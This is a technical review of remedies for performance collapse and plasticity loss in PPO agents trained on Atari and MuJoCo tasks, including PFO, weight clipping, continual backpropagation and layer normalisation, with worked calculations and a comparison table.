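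Of all the changes Moalla and colleagues tried, PFO gave the most consistent improvements. With PFO, no collapse remained on Phoenix or NameThisGame, and the best scores rose slightly. The researchers also ran it on MuJoCo but claim an end to collapse only for the two Atari games.

The box plots behind this result combine runs with all three epoch counts. On Phoenix, the agents trained with four epochs apparently did not collapse within 100 million frames even without PFO. The agents that PFO rescued must therefore be those trained with six or eight epochs, so the plot can't show whether PFO prevents collapse at the usual four.

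The better evidence for ordinary use is the 200-million-step Phoenix run at four epochs, in which plain PPO collapsed. Moalla and colleagues report that PFO on the last hidden layer "mitigates the collapse". If all five plain agents collapsed and none of the five PFO agents did, the probability of that split by chance would be 1 in 252. That result would still be compatible with a collapse rate of up to 45% under PFO, and the run does not show what happens at 400 million steps.

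PFO adds little memory or compute overhead. It stores one extra set of pre-activations per rollout, about half a million numbers for the last layer, and computes one more loss term.

### One network for actor and critic

Moalla and colleagues also let the actor and critic share every layer except the output layers, so that both losses train the same features. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, sharing reduced collapse. The highest ranks fell a lot and the lowest rose, so the ranks clustered at low but workable values. Pre-activation norms and excess ratios were lower, and scores were good. Good scores on these games evidently don't require high rank, as long as the rank doesn't become extremely low.

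A plausible reason is that when rewards are frequent, the critic always has something to predict, so its gradient keeps training the shared layers to distinguish screens even when the actor's gradient has faded.

The same change was harmful on Gravitar, where the rank collapsed completely, norms and excess ratios became very high, and the score collapsed. Because rewards are rare in this game, the critic learns poor features, and in a shared network the actor uses them too.

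To check that rarity was responsible, Moalla and colleagues made Phoenix sparse by deleting each reward with a probability of 90%. At four epochs, sharing now hurt performance on Phoenix, where it had helped before. Suppose an agent normally earns a point every 20 steps. After masking, the next point is about 200 steps away on average, and with γ = 0.99 its discounted weight drops from 82% to 13%. Random deletion also makes rewards noisier, since the same shot may score one time and not another, so the test doesn't isolate rarity perfectly. Moalla and colleagues also warn against using reward frequency to compare tasks from different families, such as an Atari game and a MuJoCo robot.

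OpenAI's Atari code uses one network for both the policy and the value function, so its users already have some protection against collapse on games with frequent rewards. How long this protection lasts is unknown, because Moalla and colleagues report a 200-million-step test of PFO but not of sharing the network.

### L2 regularisation on the ant

L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Its gradient on a weight w is λw, where λ is the weight decay, so the weight stops growing when this pull balances the average gradient g from the task:

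w = g / λ.

With g = 0.0001, the weight settles at 1 if λ = 10⁻⁴ and at 0.1 if λ = 10⁻³.

Dohare and colleagues report in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that, on the ant with constant friction, L2 regularisation prevented the decline only with a large weight decay of 10⁻³. Performance still fell substantially with smaller values and was always low with larger ones. Even at 10⁻³, the agent remained stuck with a mediocre policy because its weights were too small for it to commit to good behaviour.

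Small weights have this effect because the reduction compounds across layers. The ant's actor has two hidden layers and therefore three sets of weights. In a ReLU network of this depth without biases, halving every weight multiplies the output by ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. The mean torques then stay close to zero and vary little between states, so the ant can't push hard with one leg at the right moment. L2 regularisation may also keep the action noise high, which Grieco and colleagues consider the real reason it helps.

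### Continual backpropagation

A weaker penalty leaves the agent room to learn a good gait but no longer protects the network by itself. Dohare and colleagues therefore combined a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ with *continual backpropagation*, which keeps recycling the least useful units. The score for unit i is its contribution utility:

uᵢ ← 0.99 uᵢ + 0.01 × |hᵢ| × Σₖ |wᵢₖ|,

where hᵢ is the unit's output and wᵢₖ is its weight to unit k in the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at that step. A more active unit with an output of 3 contributes less, 0.09, if its outgoing weights add up to only 0.03.

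After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It counts the mature units, meaning those that have gone more than m updates since they were last reset.
2. It adds ρ times that count to a running total, where ρ is the replacement rate.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it resets the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total.

The reset unit gets new random input weights, and its output weights are set to zero so that it doesn't initially affect the policy. This also makes its utility zero, so without the waiting period of m updates, the algorithm would immediately reset it again.

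Dohare and colleagues give an example from image recognition. With 512 units and ρ = 10⁻⁵, the running total of units due for replacement grows by 0.00512 per update, so the layer resets one unit about every 200 updates. The ant experiments used ρ = 10⁻⁴ and m = 10,000 in layers of 256 units. When all the units are mature, the total grows by 0.0256 per update, which gives one reset every 39 updates.

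In the long run the reset rate is lower, because many units are waiting to mature. If M units are mature, the algorithm resets ρM of them per update, and each then waits m updates, so ρMm units are waiting at any time. Here ρm = 1, so half of the layer is waiting, and a reset comes every 78 updates. At the standard 320 gradient steps per rollout, that is about four units per layer per rollout. Although the algorithm changes very little in any one step, half of each layer is less than about 31 rollouts old at any time.

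Continual backpropagation combined with L2 regularisation kept the ant's score rising throughout. It also removed the decline on Hopper and Walker, including the part that remained on Walker with L2 regularisation alone. Performance was sensitive to the replacement rate but not to the weight decay. Dohare and colleagues do not present continual backpropagation without L2 regularisation because its results varied too much with the settings.

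Other ways of refreshing the network did less well on the ant task. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all weights and adds a little noise, did not improve markedly on L2 regularisation. At fixed intervals, ReDo resets every unit whose activity is below a threshold. After a search over 15 settings, ReDo with a small weight penalty beat standard PPO, but its score still declined and was lower than with L2 regularisation alone. Dohare and colleagues call this comparison preliminary.

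### Weight clipping

Weight clipping changes a weight only when it exceeds a limit, whereas L2 regularisation continually pulls every weight towards zero, including useful ones. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues base the limit on the layer's initialisation. If a layer's weights are initialised uniformly between −s and s, the method clips every weight and bias to the range [−κs, κs] after each optimiser step.

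A common choice is s = 1/√n for a layer with n inputs. With 64 inputs, s is 0.125, and κ = 3 confines each weight to between −0.375 and 0.375. Elsayed and colleagues tried κ = 1, 3 and 5 and used 3 on every MuJoCo task except Ant, where 5 worked better.

They also proved that clipping bounds how sharply the network's output can respond to its input, but the bound is loose. For a Hopper actor with 11 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 3 outputs, it is roughly 1,600 at κ = 3, ignoring biases. The bound therefore allows a change of 0.01 in one sensor reading to change the outputs by a total of 16, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the policy changes slowly, and experiments have to show it.

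In those experiments, the clipped version kept improving on the tasks where ordinary PPO declined. The KL divergence between the old and new policies grew during ordinary training but stayed small with clipping. Clipping also reduced the size of the weights and the share of saturated tanh units (those with outputs beyond ±0.95). On Ant, where the limit was looser, weight size and saturation fell less, but the KL divergence still fell a lot. Smaller weights may therefore not fully explain the smaller policy updates, and a steadier sigma is another possible cause.

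The published curves omit the tasks where PPO doesn't collapse, so they can't show whether clipping lowers the score on those tasks. Users who don't yet know whether PPO will collapse on their task need that information. Choosing κ by the MuJoCo scores also makes the method look slightly better than it is.

### Pulling weights back towards their starting values

Another family of remedies returns the weights to the kind of values they had at the start of training, when the network could learn easily. Juliani and Ash tested two versions with PPO. *Regenerative regularisation* penalises the squared distance between the current weights and their original values. *Soft shrink+perturb* mixes a trace of new random weights into the old ones after every gradient step:

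w ← (1 − β)w + β × w_random.

With β set to 10⁻⁶, the value that worked best, a weight with no other gradient would halve in about 690,000 steps. A Phoenix run of 200 million frames at four epochs has about 1.04 million steps, which would shrink such a weight to 35% of its original value.

Both versions prevented plasticity loss on the changing mazes and on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, whether the researchers shuffled the pixels, replaced the levels or added new levels to the old ones. Each condition had five seeds. L2 regularisation, ordinary shrink+perturb and ReDo also helped in the mazes, though ReDo helped least. Resetting the final layer failed in all three conditions, and "plasticity injection", which adds a new output layer on top of a frozen one, did worse than doing nothing. The best coefficient for regenerative regularisation was 100 times larger on CoinRun than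 in the mazes, so the method needs tuning for each task.

These experiments do not test whether the remedies stop performance collapse. Juliani and Ash extended some runs to find out how long a round should be, and they saw no collapse on unchanged tasks, so there was nothing for a remedy to prevent. They expect that what helps with changing tasks will often help with collapse too, which is reasonable but unproven.

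Their one fixed environment is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent keeps meeting new screens as it explores many rooms. All agents had an added exploration bonus, and across 20 replicates those with either remedy scored higher than those with neither. Soft shrink+perturb used a β of only 10⁻⁸ there, which would shrink a weight by about 1% in a million gradient steps, so the gain is hard to attribute to smaller weights.

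### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's pre-activations separately for each input, so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the activation function. In a layer of 512 units, the pre-activation norm is then √512 ≈ 22.6 however large the weights become. (Most implementations add a trained scale and shift, which can move it again.)

Layer normalisation can also reactivate dead units. Suppose three ReLU units have pre-activations of −1, −2 and −6. Without normalisation, all three output zero. Their mean is −3 and their standard deviation is 2.16, so normalisation changes the values to 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39, which makes two units active. Unless all the values are equal, some must lie above the mean, so normalisation can't leave every feature at zero, as happens at the end of an Atari collapse. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024),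 a survey, cites experiments in which layer normalisation revived dead ReLU units by giving them a gradient again.

Once a layer is normalised, doubling its incoming weights doesn't change its output, but it halves the relative change that an Adam step of fixed size makes to those weights. Growing weights therefore act like a falling learning rate, which may stabilise late training or slow learning to a halt.

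Juliani and Ash found that layer normalisation prevented plasticity loss on the training levels but was erratic on unseen levels, where it did worse than an agent with no remedy after pixel shuffling. Combining it with soft shrink+perturb or regenerative regularisation fixed both problems. Dohare and colleagues found that online normalisation made plasticity loss worse on shuffled handwritten digits. The network had fewer dead units at first but more later. Online normalisation averages over past inputs, so this finding may not apply to layer normalisation.

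*Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) compares plain networks with ones that have layer normalisation and residual connections, which let signals skip layers, in PPO training of simulated walking robots. On three robots, with five seeds per setting, the networks with these additions had a feature rank about 17 to 24 dimensions higher. Scores were comparable, so the higher rank did not improve returns in healthy runs. It remains unknown whether it would delay collapse. Moalla and colleagues used no normalisation layers, and they list this as a limit on how far their results generalise.

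### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies compare more remedies side by side, but nearly always on tasks that change. In their long ant runs with changing friction, McCutcheon and colleagues also tested their own method, calibrated partial resets, which periodically pulls each unit's weights part of the way towards fresh starting weights. The pull weakens as the unit's gradient rises above the layer's average. Units at or below the average get the full pull, a unit 10% above it gets about a third, and one 20% above gets about 8%.

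It was the only method without a collapse, defined here as a fall of at least 8,000 points that lasts four million steps. The ranking of the other methods depends on that definition. With a threshold of 10,000, ReDo and a similar method called ReGraMa also had no collapses, but scores bottom out near −2,000, so a run must first reach about 8,000 to fall that far. An agent that never learns to run well would therefore show no collapse.

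The remaining comparisons are less relevant to the question. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) trained PPO for 1.2 billion steps with eight seeds, switching between four miniature Atari games. Ordinary PPO lost its ability to learn, while a modified Adam optimiser preserved it. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) covers L2 regularisation, layer normalisation with L2, and continual backpropagation with L2, on Slippery Ant. *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for such remedies, also uses a sequence of tasks. In it, a simulated dog learns to stand, walk, run and trot for one million steps each, which is far too short to reveal a collapse at 20 million steps.

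### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | What it bounds | Where tested | Run length | Seeds | Effect on collapse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFO | change in pre-activations per rollout | Phoenix, NameThisGame | 100 million frames; 200 million steps on Phoenix | 5 per epoch setting | none left at 100 million; mitigated at 200 million | one extra loss term and a coefficient |
| Shared actor and critic | nothing directly; the critic's loss shapes the features | Phoenix, NameThisGame, Gravitar | 100 million frames | 5 per epoch setting | reduced with frequent rewards, worse with rare ones | less computation than two networks |
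| L2 regularisation | size of all weights | Ant (constant friction), Hopper, Walker | 50 million steps on Ant, up to 100 million elsewhere | 30 on Ant | reduced; some decline on Walker | mediocre final policy |
| Continual backpropagation with L2 | size of weights and number of idle units | Ant (constant friction), Hopper, Walker | 50 million steps on Ant, up to 100 million elsewhere | 30 on Ant | prevented within these runs | tracking every unit; sensitive to replacement rate |
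| Weight clipping | range of each weight | MuJoCo tasks where PPO declined | past the point of decline | 30 | prevented on the tasks shown | one extra operation per step; κ needs choosing |
| Regenerative regularisation, soft shrink+perturb | distance from starting weights | mazes and CoinRun with changes; Montezuma's Revenge | ten rounds in the changing tasks | 5; 20 on Montezuma's Revenge | untested | a coefficient that varies by task |
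| Layer normalisation | scale of pre-activations | mazes and CoinRun with changes | ten rounds | 5 | untested | new architecture; erratic on unseen levels |
| Calibrated partial resets | drift of weakly trained units | Ant with changing friction | 400 million steps | 15 | none, on a changing task | tracking every unit |

The table doesn't show which remedy works best, because hardly any two were tested on the same collapse. Moalla and colleagues tested PFO on Atari with a constant learning rate and separate networks. The weight-clipping runs used MuJoCo and annealing, and the ant runs changed Adam's decay rates along with everything else. No study has compared all of these remedies on one unchanging task, with the standard settings, in runs that continue past the point where ordinary PPO fails.

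The evidence favours different remedies on Atari and MuJoCo. For an Atari agent with separate networks, PFO is the only one of these remedies reported to succeed at four epochs and 200 million steps. On MuJoCo, continual backpropagation with L2 regularisation has been tested in the longest runs, but weight clipping is much simpler to add to existing code.
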